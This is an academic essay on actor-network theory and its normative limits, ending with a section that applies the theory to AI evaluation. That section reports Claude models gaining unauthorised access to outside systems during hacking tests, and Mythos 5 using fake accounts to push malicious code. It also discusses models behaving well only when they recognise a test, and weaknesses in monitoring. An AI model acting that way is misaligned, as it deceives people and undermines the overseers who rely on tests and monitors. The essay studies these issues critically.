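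Winner was attacking social constructivism as a whole. Philip Brey, who starts from Winner's critique in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, treats ANT as distinct from the strong and mild versions, so the complaint may not apply to ANT. Callon did report a consequence, the earnings of the St Brieuc fishermen a decade after the project began, although he put it in a note.

Winner's earlier essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), includes a case that shows what researchers can miss by ending a study too soon. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests a row of tomatoes in a single pass, and plant breeders produced tougher tomatoes that could survive it. The machine was expensive and suited large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the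 industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. A researcher who followed the engineers only until growers adopted the machine would have a complete story of translation that included the tomatoes but omitted the lost jobs.

None of Winner's premises requires that people and machines be described alike. The researcher could continue the study for another ten years and talk to farm workers. But generalised symmetry does make the omission easier, for a reason Winner did not give. A soft tomato makes a difference, and so counts as an actant, because breeders had to produce a harder one. A picker who loses her job and moves away quietly has no effect on the machine's success, so the researcher has no reason under the definition of an actant to include her. Callon and Latour needed a criterion that both people and things could meet, so they could use affecting an outcome but not being harmed by it.

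They could answer that the picker makes a difference to what happens in her own town. That is true, but somebody has to decide that the town's story is worth telling, and will probably do so because people there got hurt.

### Flat descriptions of unequal parties

Andrea Whittle and André Spicer (2008) accepted in "Is Actor Network Theory Critique?" that ANT is useful for analysing how organising gets done. But they argued that it could not support a critical account of organisations, because it leaned towards realism about things, positivism about knowledge and conservatism about politics.

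The first of these charges depends on generalised symmetry. To describe what a machine contributed, the analyst has to treat its capacities as more or less settled, which can make the arrangement around it look harder to change than it is. The charge of positivism objects to applying one ready-made vocabulary to every case, and Latour partly accepts it when he wishes for a poorer vocabulary. The charge of conservatism is that analysts follow managers but offer no grounds for objecting to them, and an analyst could be guilty of this without mentioning a machine.

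ANT handles change better than Whittle and Spicer allow. Star, a critical reader of ANT, thought its great strength was showing that any technology "might have been otherwise". But an arrangement can be optional without giving anyone a grievance, as with the convention that red means stop.

In *What has become of critique?*, Tom Mills objects to how ANT treats power. He argues that large inequalities persist because institutions maintain them, and that words like "capitalism" and "patriarchy" usefully describe these patterns. Latour tells researchers to keep their descriptions flat and to treat power as a result that needs explaining, never as an explanation. Mills worries that this advice leaves ANT unable to question the powerful. He explicitly grants that describing people and objects symmetrically does not make them the same, but he objects to symmetry between strong and weak parties.

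Law discussed that symmetry through an exchange between F. Scott Fitzgerald and Ernest Hemingway. Fitzgerald said that the rich are different from us, and Hemingway replied, "Yes, they have more money." Actor-network theorists had sided with Hemingway, arguing that treating the powerful as a different kind of being only adds to their power. Law came to think that both novelists could be right, because a difference in amount can turn into a difference in kind. If slightly more people buy IBM computers than Acorns, compatibility soon makes the IBM the better choice, regardless of the machines' merits. An analyst who sees only a difference in size will miss the point at which one party no longer has a real choice.

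In a defence that Mills quotes, Latour says that anyone who hears about a "structure" or an "empire" should ask which building and which bureau it can be found in. This can be more awkward for powerful people than a general denunciation, because it produces names and addresses. Mills praises work in this spirit, including Eyal Weizman's on the architecture of the Israeli occupation. But some inequalities can't be traced to particular places. Women may earn less than men across a thousand firms, none of which decided that they should, and the pattern will appear only in the statistics. Mills thinks a sociologist who finds such a pattern can call it patriarchy without believing in a hidden entity that causes it. That seems right, and Latour has little reason to disagree, since he allows such terms as shorthand.

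Mills also shows that ANT authors apply their rule unevenly. Callon tells sociologists to stop denouncing economists' simplified models and study how the models help to make markets, but Latour likens the work of critical sociologists such as Pierre Bourdieu to conspiracy theory. If economists deserve to be followed patiently, so does Bourdieu. The criticism is fair, but it applies to how these authors use the rule, not to the rule itself. Using it consistently would mean describing Bourdieu and the economists with equal patience, which would still not show which of them was right about markets.

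Later authors have returned to studying capital. One is Fabian Muniesa, in *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory* (2020), edited by Anders Blok, Ignacio Farías and Celia Roberts. According to the editors, he treats capital as a kind of translation that converts things into assets, and critique as the examination of tensions in how people do this. Such a study could show in detail how a forest became an investment and who stopped gathering firewood there as a result, but it would not by itself settle whether anybody owes those people compensation.

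### Listing the losers and judging the loss

An ANT study can list many losers. To find them, the researcher has to study people other than the network's builders, continue the study after the network has settled, and look for people whom it affected but who had no effect on it. Callon's rules allow all of this. The list will still be incomplete, because it can't include people who would have gained from an alternative that nobody built.

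Even a complete list would not show who was wronged, because people can lose without anyone having wronged them. Star writes that every enrolment destroys "the world of the non-enrolled", and gives Pasteur's success as an example. She counts immunology, herbal wisdom, acupuncture and the relationship between ecology and health among the knowledge that it pushed aside. But a doctor whose patients left because his treatments did not work also lost his world. To tell him apart from someone with a real grievance, we have to know which treatments worked and whether anybody competed unfairly.

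Some losses also matter more than others. Star places her trouble with onions on a continuum with that of people in wheelchairs who cannot get through a door, and says that theirs is much more serious. This ranking is uncontroversial, but it comes from ordinary moral judgement, and counting the extra minutes each of them spends would not produce it.

The analyst and the supposed loser sometimes disagree about whether there was a loss. Star tells of a student, Jan, who was considering transsexual surgery and for a time enjoyed living as neither clearly male nor clearly female. The clinic wanted Jan to dress like a conventional woman to prove she was serious. When the insurer unexpectedly agreed to pay, Jan had the operation quickly and rang Star to be congratulated. Star sees an exercise of power in this and "a certain kind of loss". She may be right that the clinic's demands were oppressive,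 but Jan had wanted the surgery and seemed pleased with it. An analyst who followed the actor would therefore judge the costs differently from Star.

Readers often take a list of casualties as an accusation, whatever its author intended. Michael Guggenheim, in a chapter of the Blok and Farías volume, recalls that natural scientists took descriptions of their laboratories as attacks, although Latour insisted that he loved science. Guggenheim thinks ANT has always been full of critical judgements and that its researchers should be more open about them. He calls the step from how things are to how they ought to be a "loose translation", a large jump of the kind that ANT researchers distrust in other people's work. When they leave that step out, readers draw their own conclusions about what ought to be, and those conclusions differ.

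Some later ANT authors have tried to take the step under the heading of care. Daniel López-Gómez, in the same volume, looks back on his study of a Spanish telecare service, which gave older people living alone a pendant with an alarm button. The service met a real need. In 2002 the newspaper *El País* reported that 76 people aged 65 or over had died alone at home in Madrid the previous year. López-Gómez at first studied how installers, operators and users made the system work, and where it met resistance, such as from users who wouldn't open the door to the installers or wouldn't wear the pendant. He later felt that this approach had let him record the struggles without being moved by them.

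The alarm's users, mostly women of about 80, preferred to talk about other things. Many already had their own arrangements, such as a daily phone call to a relative. Some rolled up the bedroom blind every morning to show the neighbours that they were all right. The alarm made these habits less necessary, so the women had fewer chances to look after others in return. Managers and designers ignored this and saw users' reluctance as a barrier to overcome. But the old arrangements could exhaust the relatives and neighbours who kept them up, and most of the women had accepted the alarm because they did not want to be a burden.

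This is an excellent list of gains and losses, including small ones that the service's managers had missed. López-Gómez says that researchers should then take sides and answer for the consequences, but without relying on any general principle. He is right that no principle will settle every case of this kind. Still, one researcher might choose the blind because it kept the women in touch with their neighbours, and another might choose the button because it could save a life. Both would care about the women, so they would need a further reason to prefer one over the other.

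## Standards of good and bad translation proposed from within the theory

Latour looked for such a reason in the 1990s. His search bears on premise 4 of the charge, that ANT's rules forbid the analyst to supply a standard of success, a baseline or an account of who can be wronged. In *How to Talk About the Body?*, Latour (2004) borrowed a test for telling good science from bad. It came from the Belgian philosophers Isabelle Stengers, who trained as a chemist, and Vinciane Despret, who trained as a psychologist. He remarks that science studies had carefully avoided offering such a test.

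### Telling smells apart

Latour starts with the training of "noses" for the perfume industry. A trainee arrives able to do little more than tell sweet smells from foul ones. Over a week, a teacher presents her with pure fragrances, moving from strong contrasts to slight ones, until she can pick out one smell behind another. Latour calls her inarticulate before the course because she responds to very different smells in the same way. She becomes articulate when each smell makes her respond differently. He also applies the term to a chemist whose instruments can register a single displaced atom.

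He wants to replace statements, which are true or false, with propositions, which are articulate or inarticulate. A statement is true if it matches the world, and once someone confirms the match there is nothing more to say. A proposition, a term he takes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead by way of Stengers, is something that a person or thing puts forward. It offers resistance but is still open to negotiation. It becomes more articulate as it registers more differences, and it never registers them all.

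Latour admits that if articulation can't separate good from bad, it will look like one more plea for multiplicity, whereas the old theory could at least separate true from false. His example of the perfume course does have a standard of accuracy. He says that the set of flasks serves as the de facto standard, so a trainee who smells violet where the teacher has put rose has made a mistake, however fine the distinction she thinks she is drawing. Latour prefers not to describe the training as a gain in accuracy, but a perfume company that hires her will describe it that way.

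### Putting the question at risk

One of the eight features Latour lists for the Stengers–Despret test is that it sorts particular experiments, papers and laboratories, never whole disciplines. Karl Popper, by contrast, wanted a general rule that would count physics as science and exclude Marxism and psychoanalysis. Stengers and Despret think that knowledge is a rare event that no method can guarantee, and that a success in one field doesn't carry over to another.

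Good research must also be interesting, meaning that it connects the thing under study to other things. Latour includes "simply accurate" in his list of faults. A laboratory that reports "A is B, is C, is D" has added something that it would not have added by reporting "A is A".

The test also requires research to be risky. Stengers and Despret want experiments in which the thing under study can show the scientist that she asked the wrong question. Popper asked scientists to look for observations that could refute their theories, but they think this leaves the scientist with too much control, because she alone decides what to ask.

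This is harder to arrange with people than with things, so researchers applying the test must look for recalcitrance. Larvae and chemicals are indifferent to an experiment and readily ruin it. Latour writes that "Human science laboratories rarely explode!" because people tend to behave as they think the scientist expects, and the scientist mistakes their politeness for a solid result.

Latour's main example of failure is Stanley Milgram's study of obedience in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The volunteers did not know the shocks were fake, and in the best-known version about two thirds of them went to the highest setting. Milgram took this as evidence that ordinary people readily obey authority. Latour thinks the study shows only what people will do for a scientist. In any other setting, he thinks,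 they would have punched Milgram in the face. In *Stengers’shibbolet* (Latour, 1997), his foreword to a collection of Stengers's essays, he calls Milgram "the only torturer in town" and complains that the study would pass Popper's test.

Latour's judgment is unfair to Milgram, who ran about twenty versions of his experiment and deliberately varied the authority. When an apparently ordinary participant gave the orders, only a fifth of the volunteers continued to the highest shock, and when two experimenters contradicted each other, none did. These versions gave the volunteers real chances to object, and they partly support Latour's suspicion that the white coat mattered. Someone who knows about them could apply the criterion as carefully as Latour does and conclude, unlike him, that Milgram's research meets it.

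According to Latour, Stengers faults Freud for removing from his method what most needed study, which is how easily people influence one another. Freud worried that patients under hypnosis gave him whatever he suggested, so he replaced it with psychoanalysis, which was meant to keep his own influence out. Hypnosis therefore passes Stengers's test and psychoanalysis fails it. A patient choosing between them would still need other evidence about which one works.

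The test also requires researchers to give whatever they study chances to differ from what they expected. Despret's example, in the same journal issue as Latour's article, is Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to tiny movements that the questioners made without knowing it. By asking what Hans was doing instead of counting, Pfungst also learned something about people, which a duller investigator would have missed by reporting only that horses can't count.

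A kind interviewer can drown out an answer as thoroughly as a cold one, and Latour says that neither distance nor empathy makes good science. He judges an inquiry by whether it has left a larger repertoire of actions than it started with. If it hasn't, "money has been spent in vain". Taken literally, this standard means that a second drug trial is wasted if it finds exactly what the first one found, although doctors have good reason to want it. Latour could answer that the second trial might have come out differently, but then the standard should be the risk that researchers ran, whether or not anything changed.

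Another criterion separates good generalisations from bad ones. Biologists generalise well if they bring genes into accounts of growth, behaviour and disease and let each account change their idea of what a gene does, and badly if they use genes to dismiss every question that other fields had asked in different terms. Latour also discusses the philosopher Paul Churchland, who carried a scan of his wife's brain in his wallet and expected people to look at such images one day as lovingly as they now look at faces. Latour accepts the scan if it adds to what people can notice about each other, but objects if it is supposed to make faces irrelevant.

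Stengers and the chemist Ilya Prigogine made a similar complaint about physics. The equations of classical mechanics work equally well with time running backwards, but smoke never goes back down a chimney. Stengers thought that physicists who dismissed this difference had given up too much for their success. Yet astronomers use those equations to predict eclipses decades ahead, so if the equations fail the test, it is measuring something other than reliability.

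The last feature concerns what Latour calls the common world. Scientists who explain people's conduct by forces those people are unaware of should give them a chance to reject the explanation, and not only as a matter of feelings or culture. This extends the test to politics, and in the foreword Latour applies it to radical pamphlets that find white male capitalists dominating every subject they examine. He objects that the writers knew the answer before they began and ran no risk of learning anything else.

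By this test, the research at St Brieuc Bay was poor, a judgement that Callon withheld. The three researchers altered their collectors when the larvae failed to anchor, but they gave the ordinary fishermen no chance to object, and after the raid they set out to educate them. The test does not explain why this was also an injustice to the fishermen and not to anyone else.

The test also allows a judgement that Latour's 1987 rule about settled science did not. By this test, the agreement of Soviet biologists under Lysenko was poor evidence because they could not safely object, and an official could have known that at the time.

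### Two judges and an invented study of bees

Suppose six ecologists want to know why wild bees are disappearing from a farming region. They net bees by hand in 12 meadows, can tell 40 species apart, and suspect a pesticide. Money is short, so they present the project to a fruit growers' association as a study of how to secure pollination. The association pays for cameras in 200 orchards. The cameras log blossom visits at every hour but can sort bees only into three sizes. In the second year the data suggest that hedges matter more than the pesticide, and the ecologists rewrite their question. Growers dispute the project's maps and get several corrected. Twenty-five of the 40 species never visit fruit blossom, so nobody records them any more.

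One judge thinks the alliance has improved the agenda. The ecologists gave up a favourite hypothesis when the evidence from the bees did not support it, and they listened when the growers objected. Their work now connects bees with hedges, weather and varieties of fruit. It even registers more differences, if differences can be counted. The old survey sorted its bees into 480 categories (40 species in 12 meadows), while the new one has 14,400 (three sizes, 200 orchards, 24 hours), 30 times as many.

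The other judge thinks the alliance has corrupted it. No camera points at twenty-five species, so they can no longer surprise anybody and could die out without changing the data. "Pollination" has become a bad generalisation that treats most of the region's bees as irrelevant. The growers could object because they were paying, but botanists and beekeepers, who might have spoken up for the missing species, never saw the plans.

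The judges agree on the facts and apply the same test, but they disagree about which contrasts are important. Every instrument leaves something out, and Latour accuses bad scientists of having eliminated "most of the important contrasts they should have retained", so counting categories can't resolve the disagreement. Whether 25 species are worth more than thousands of hourly records depends on whether the research is for the sake of fruit or wild bees, and the ecologists changed their position on that when they approached the growers.

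The test's baseline is what people could do and notice before the inquiry. But distance from that baseline counts as a gain, so an agenda that an ally had completely transformed might score very well. The test is more useful in cruder cases. If the association had forbidden the ecologists to publish anything about pesticides, both judges would have failed the project.

### Who must be consulted, and in what order

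In *Politics of Nature* (1999), Latour objects to the usual practice of having scientists establish the facts before everyone else argues about values. He points out that the cloned sheep already exists by the time anyone raises the ethics of cloning. He proposes replacing the division between facts and values with two powers, which *Notes from Bruno Latour Politics and Nature* describes, drawing on the book's summary.

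The power to take into account comes first and has two requirements. Perplexity means staying alert to newcomers, such as an unfamiliar disease, and not reducing their number for convenience. Consultation means hearing from those who can speak about the newcomers before deciding what to do with them. The power to put in order comes next. Hierarchy means ranking the newcomers against what the community already accepts, and institution means treating the result as settled. Through a further power, follow-up, the community keeps track of what happened so that it can learn from it.

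The procedure keeps generalised symmetry. Latour (2018), in *Outline of a Parliament of Things*, would bring all spokespersons together, whatever they speak for, so a botanist representing orchids would sit with a delegate of the fruit growers. Under this procedure, the second judge of the bee study would also have a clear complaint, that the ecologists and the association ranked fruit first without consulting the botanists. But if those two groups went back, heard everyone out and still put fruit first, they would have followed the procedure and the 25 species would be no better off.

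Latour accepts such results. About 8,000 people a year were dying on French roads when he wrote the book, and he says the French had in effect ranked fast cars and alcohol above those lives. He wants people to admit such rankings openly and allow appeals against them. That would make the decision more honest, but the procedure has no rule under which 8,000 deaths are too many.

Turner (2015), in *Travels without a donkey*, admires Latour's studies of laboratories and courts but calls his new politics "wishful thinking" that comes from overextending metaphors and diagrams. Latour blames the separation of science from politics on Plato's myth of the cave, in which a few wise men leave a dark prison, see reality and return to rule the prisoners. His remedy is to refuse to enter the cave. Turner replies that thinkers have been reworking this image for more than two thousand years, and that expecting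 to get rid of it by deciding to is itself rationalist. Wilding, in *Naturphilosophie Redivivus*, argues that Latour often repeats, without realising it, moves that German philosophers made in Kant's lifetime. Both criticisms count against Latour's claim to have diagnosed and escaped a whole tradition. They do less damage to the four requirements, because adopting those does not require any opinion on Plato.

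Callon, Pierre Lascoumes and Yannick Barthe worked out a more practical version in *Acting in an Uncertain World* (2001). They studied what they call hybrid forums, where experts, officials and lay people jointly investigate a problem that none of them yet understands. They judge a forum by how early lay people join the research, how varied and independent the groups are, whether spokespersons represent anybody, and whether participants can argue their case properly and continue to do so over time.

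Woburn, Massachusetts, is one of their examples. In the 1970s, families there noticed that an unusual number of children had leukaemia, and they suspected the water. They gathered cases themselves and later worked with Harvard biostatisticians, who found a link with two contaminated wells. The problem would have taken longer to come to light if officials had waited for experts to raise the alarm. These criteria would also have helped the fishermen of St Brieuc Bay, since asking whether the delegates represented anybody might have exposed the weakness of their promise.

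However, lay people can join early, organise well, persist for years and still be wrong. British parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism also collected cases and found a researcher to work with. A 2002 study of more than half a million Danish children found no link. Callon and his co-authors could rightly say that a good forum would have included epidemiologists and the parents of children at risk of measles, but the forum would then have relied on the epidemiologists' methods to find out who was right. *Friends or Foes of Nonhumans* notes that a hybrid forum also has to settle who counts as a relevant participant. If the forum decides, its existing members will choose the rest, and if someone else decides, that person needs a view about who has a stake.

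### Different conditions for different practices

Latour came to think that ANT had been "very bad at defining differences", as he said in an interview quoted by Lezaun. It had described laboratories, courts and churches in the same terms, and so missed what matters in each. His correction, *An Inquiry into Modes of Existence* (2012), distinguishes fifteen modes, including law, religion, politics and the kind of reference scientists pursue. It gives each mode its own felicity conditions, the conditions under which something done in that mode succeeds.

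For Latour, a political speech succeeds if it brings a group into existence and keeps it going. Suppose the president of the fruit growers' association tells a meeting, "We growers are the guardians of the bees." This is factually false, because half of them spray while the trees are in bloom, but it may succeed as politics if growers who hear it begin to think of themselves as guardians and plant hedges. Latour would say that a listener who only checks the sentence against the facts is judging political speech by the conditions of another mode. This is a useful warning against treating every simplification for a new audience as a lie.

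Latour's scheme is less useful for judging the whole translation. As the bee study moves from a scientific survey to a meeting hall, it may gain politically while losing scientifically. An analyst can use the scheme to record both results under the right headings, but not to judge how much scientific loss a political success is worth.

Taking each practice on its own terms also has a drawback. Lezaun reports legal scholar Alain Pottage's complaint that Latour's earlier study of a French court was "too indulgent of the lawyer's sense of law". The same objection applies to the modes, since a court that scrupulously applies a cruel statute has met law's own conditions. Lezaun adds that the scheme is parochial, as Latour concedes, because it maps the values of Europe and North America and relies heavily on Christianity.

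### Choosing between versions of a disease

Mol (1999), in *Ontological politics. A word and some questions*, starts from the idea that people produce different versions of a thing by handling it differently. *Relative realities, theoretical sensitivities* (2014) describes a patient who feels pain when she walks. A surgeon treats this as a problem of anatomy and operates on her arteries, while a physiotherapist treats it as a problem in how her body works and trains her to walk further. These are more than two opinions about one disease, because they lead to different interventions and different lives afterwards. Mol calls the choice between them ontological politics. The static, easily measured version tends to prevail, even where the other matters more to daily life.

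Applied to the bee study, Mol's approach explains why the two judges talk past each other. "Wild bees" and "pollination" are different objects that people produce with different tools, so describing one accurately doesn't show that it was the right one to study. Mol holds that truthfulness is no longer a good enough guide and that people need to ask which version is appropriate, but she mostly leaves open how to answer.

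Doctors have tried to answer this question for leg pain by experiment, and the result complicates her picture. In the CLEVER trial, which Timothy Murphy and colleagues published in 2012, supervised exercise improved patients' walking on a treadmill more than arterial stents did after six months, but patients with stents reported a better quality of life. Someone still had to decide whether the easily measured outcome or the patients' own reports should count for more.

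### Whether the norms break the rules

All these proposals abandon the restraint of the scallop paper. They are easier to reconcile with symmetry about truth, which limits only how a sociologist explains a belief. Latour can call Milgram's experiment bad and still explain its fame by the same types of cause as any other experiment's. Stengers may depart from this symmetry too. In the foreword, Latour calls her "anti-anti-whiggish". Whig historians explain past science by its progress towards what we now believe. Most sociologists of science refuse to do this, and Stengers thinks their refusal misses what it means to win in science. If she explains a victory by the risks the winners took and a defeat by the losers' caution, she comes close to the habit Bloor was attacking.

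These standards are harder to reconcile with generalised symmetry, the rule that people and things be described in the same terms. The Stengers–Despret test follows the rule by applying one standard to research on both, although by that standard people are more obedient than things. The participants in hybrid forums are people, who may speak for rivers or wells. Mol's example depends on pain and daily life, which matter to a patient but not to an artery.

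Some readers think ANT has always had norms. Lezaun describes Kyle McGee's view that every link in a chain of translations has normative force, because changing how something is done changes its value. McGee adds that no criteria exist before the change. If so, an analyst can say that the growers' money changed the value of the bee study, but has no prior standard for judging whether that value rose or fell.

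Premise 4 therefore holds for the 1986 rules but not for everything ANT authors have written since. The charge's conclusion, that ANT alone yields no verdict, is better supported. Latour himself asks for science studies "supplemented by a hefty dose of normative epistemology", which implies that the theory did not contain it. Lezaun, who is broadly sympathetic, says calls to help compose a common world need an appealing account of what that world is for. In the bee study, for example, somebody would have to judge whether 25 species that pollinate no fruit are worth keeping.

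## Treating an AI model as an actor

People who test AI models have to worry that a model may be behaving well only because it is being tested, a problem that people who study wild bees don't have. Much AI safety research is about whether a model has aims that its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and whether it would pursue those aims even if that caused serious harm. In actor-network theory (ANT), the model is an actant whatever the answers, as a starfish is.

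### What the word "actant" leaves open

The American company Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models, while being tested on their hacking skills, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

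An actor-network account would describe the instructions, the error, the outside firm that built the tests and the models in the same vocabulary, which is a useful check on the search for a single culprit. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote to Congress that such incidents were a consequence of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. But preventing a fifth incident requires knowing whether the models would have stopped if they had registered that the systems were real. Fixing the connection may be enough if they would have, but otherwise it removes one opportunity and leaves the problem in place. A list of everything that contributed to the four incidents does not show what the models would have done in a situation that never arose.

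We can ask about a model's aims without deciding whether it is conscious. For safety purposes, a system has an aim if it finds another route to the same result when someone blocks the first one. Callon didn't have to decide whether the scallops' motives came from genes or God, because nothing in his account depended on them. Nobody suspected the larvae of anchoring only when researchers were watching, but a model might behave differently when it is observed.

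People do suspect this of AI models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason is improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Either would explain the better results, but the improvement should carry over outside the test only if it comes from training.

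An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is bad, meaning that it misbehaves in one out of 20 tests it does not recognise and never in tests it does. A good model never misbehaves. If a bad model would recognise none of the tests, 100 clean results lower the chance that this model is bad from 10% to less than 0.1%. If a bad model would recognise 99% of them, the same results lower it only to about 9.6%. The model has survived the same number of trials in both cases, but in the second they provide very little evidence that it is good.

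*Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence* (Venturini, 2023) applies ANT to AI, working out from theory what Latour might have made of systems such as ChatGPT. Latour once compared intelligent machines to earth-moving ones. He said that people build both to be stronger than themselves, and asked why anyone would conclude from this that the machines are escaping. Venturini adds that no AI exists apart from the people and equipment that keep it running, and he dismisses as a myth the idea that one could break free of its creators. He sees the real risks in the industry that sells people's attention.

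An AI system does depend on others, but it doesn't follow that they control it. A military government can depend on power stations whose staff never wanted it and still be outside their control. ANT itself explains power through dependence, since Latour's Pasteur became powerful through the allies he depended on. A model that needs a human to approve its code, and invents people to argue for approval, also depends on its network.

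### Reporting on a model or testing it

In 1992 Collins and Yearley argued that analysts who describe what a thing did must either repeat what experts say about it or become experts themselves. For an AI model, the first option mostly means repeating the claims of the company that sells it. Analysts could instead test the model themselves, but that takes technical skill and access to it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, has the skill to test them. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, although it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. METR had hoped to set an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly, but the tasks weren't hard enough. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate frontier research projects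 lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on a little extra information from Anthropic, so it still relied to some extent on the developer's word.

A biologist who doubted the three researchers at St Brieuc could have checked their work by hanging a towline in the bay. But Anthropic has no plans to release its Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, so outsiders can study it only with the company's permission.

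Analysts also have less expertise to defer to on AI models than on scallops. Collins and Yearley assumed that some science had routine methods for finding out what the thing in question does. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. An analyst with every available credential could still not know what the models would do. Pickering's answer to the dilemma is to follow research as it unfolds. This works for the unauthorised access, which everyone admits happened, but not for what the access reveals about the models.

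### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic regularly estimates the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that tests have missed. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern safeguards, such as monitoring, that would probably limit the harm from a misaligned model. The company lists several ways it might be wrong. For example, models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

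Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), it attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests but said its arguments probably still supported the older rating.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They did no testing and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not alter their conclusions.

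Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that such methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

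The withheld material included examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, likewise notes that only the unredacted version describes specific weaknesses in the monitoring. The company may have had a good reason to withhold these, since they would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring. But a careful reader of the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and still doesn't know how much weaker it is than it seemed.

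An actor-network study would handle much of this well. Callon showed how about a hundred larvae came to represent every scallop in a bay, and the chain of representation here is longer. The models leave transcripts of what they did. Largely automated monitors pick out a few, Anthropic's staff write a report on what they find, the reviewers summarise the report, and newspapers reduce the review to a sentence. At each step somebody speaks for whatever came earlier in the chain, and the study could show what is left out.

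It could also show that Anthropic and METR agreed on a word but not on the reasons for it. The difference matters because METR's reason will probably stop applying. A more capable model would remove it even if the model's aims and the safeguards stayed the same, whereas good evidence of alignment might carry over to the next model. In May, METR (2026) had similarly accepted Anthropic's conclusion about another risk, from AI that automates research, but found the evidence for it inadequate.

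The relations between the spokespersons would also belong in the study. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Such ties are a reason to examine METR's review more closely, but they can't show that it is mistaken. The review's most severe passages went against Anthropic's interests, which suggests that friendship didn't determine what they said. A suspicious reader could reply that the ties would have influenced the headline conclusion, where METR agreed with the company.

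To resolve that, somebody has to judge whether the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe. A complete record of who saw which document and who met whom would not settle it, and the later evidence is mixed. In November, after METR had been given much more access, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low. But METR now thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold is about speeding up research, so a model could cross it without being able to evade its developers. Still, METR's changed view suggests that estimates of capability, on which the October verdict depended, are uncertain.

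People who saw all the evidence might still disagree about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, replied in a letter that declined to supply the missing material. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

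### Asking the model

Callon could not interview the scallops, but Anthropic did something close to interviewing Mythos 5. The company gave a copy of the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft assessment of misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the model produced a review within 24 minutes, which Anthropic published in the report.

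The Claude model that reviewed Anthropic's assessment began by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It called the assessment candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about alignment. It also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

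Whether to treat this as testimony depends on what the model is reporting. A report is evidence about something to the extent that the report would have been different if the thing had been different. A thermometer reading meets that condition even though a thermometer has no beliefs. Claude's statement about the data mechanism probably meets it too, because the model had the company's records and staff could check what it wrote. Here the model is like a well-placed informant, and an analyst who ignored its statement would lose useful information.

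A model's assurances about its own aims are weak evidence, because a model with dangerous aims would have reason to give the same assurances as a harmless one, and developers train models in how to talk about themselves. When Venturini asked ChatGPT to write about AI in Latour's voice, it produced a passable imitation of his humour but no useful insight. A system that can imitate Latour on request can presumably imitate an honest assistant too. Mythos 5 posed as other people in the AI Security Institute's test, so it can assert falsehoods in pursuit of a result.

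Latour found the people in psychology experiments too obliging, and models may resemble them. In March, METR (2026) worried that a model's awareness of being evaluated weakened the tests in an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. Describing humans and nonhumans in one vocabulary has the advantage of making this resemblance easy to notice, but it doesn't show the researcher how much to discount a model's answers.

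### What Collins thinks machines lack

Human witnesses can also lie about their intentions, but we usually have some idea what to expect of them because they grew up among people like us. Collins has argued for decades that machines lack this shared upbringing. In a 1997 interview for *A la búsqueda de cánones universales de racionalidad* (Boczkowski, 1999), he traced all of his work back to reading the philosopher Peter Winch, a follower of Wittgenstein. As a student, Collins had driven around British laboratories asking how people had learned to make a certain type of laser work. He wanted to know how they had joined the way of life in which people can build one, more than where they got their information. He found that nobody succeeded from published descriptions alone, and that they needed contact with someone who had done it.

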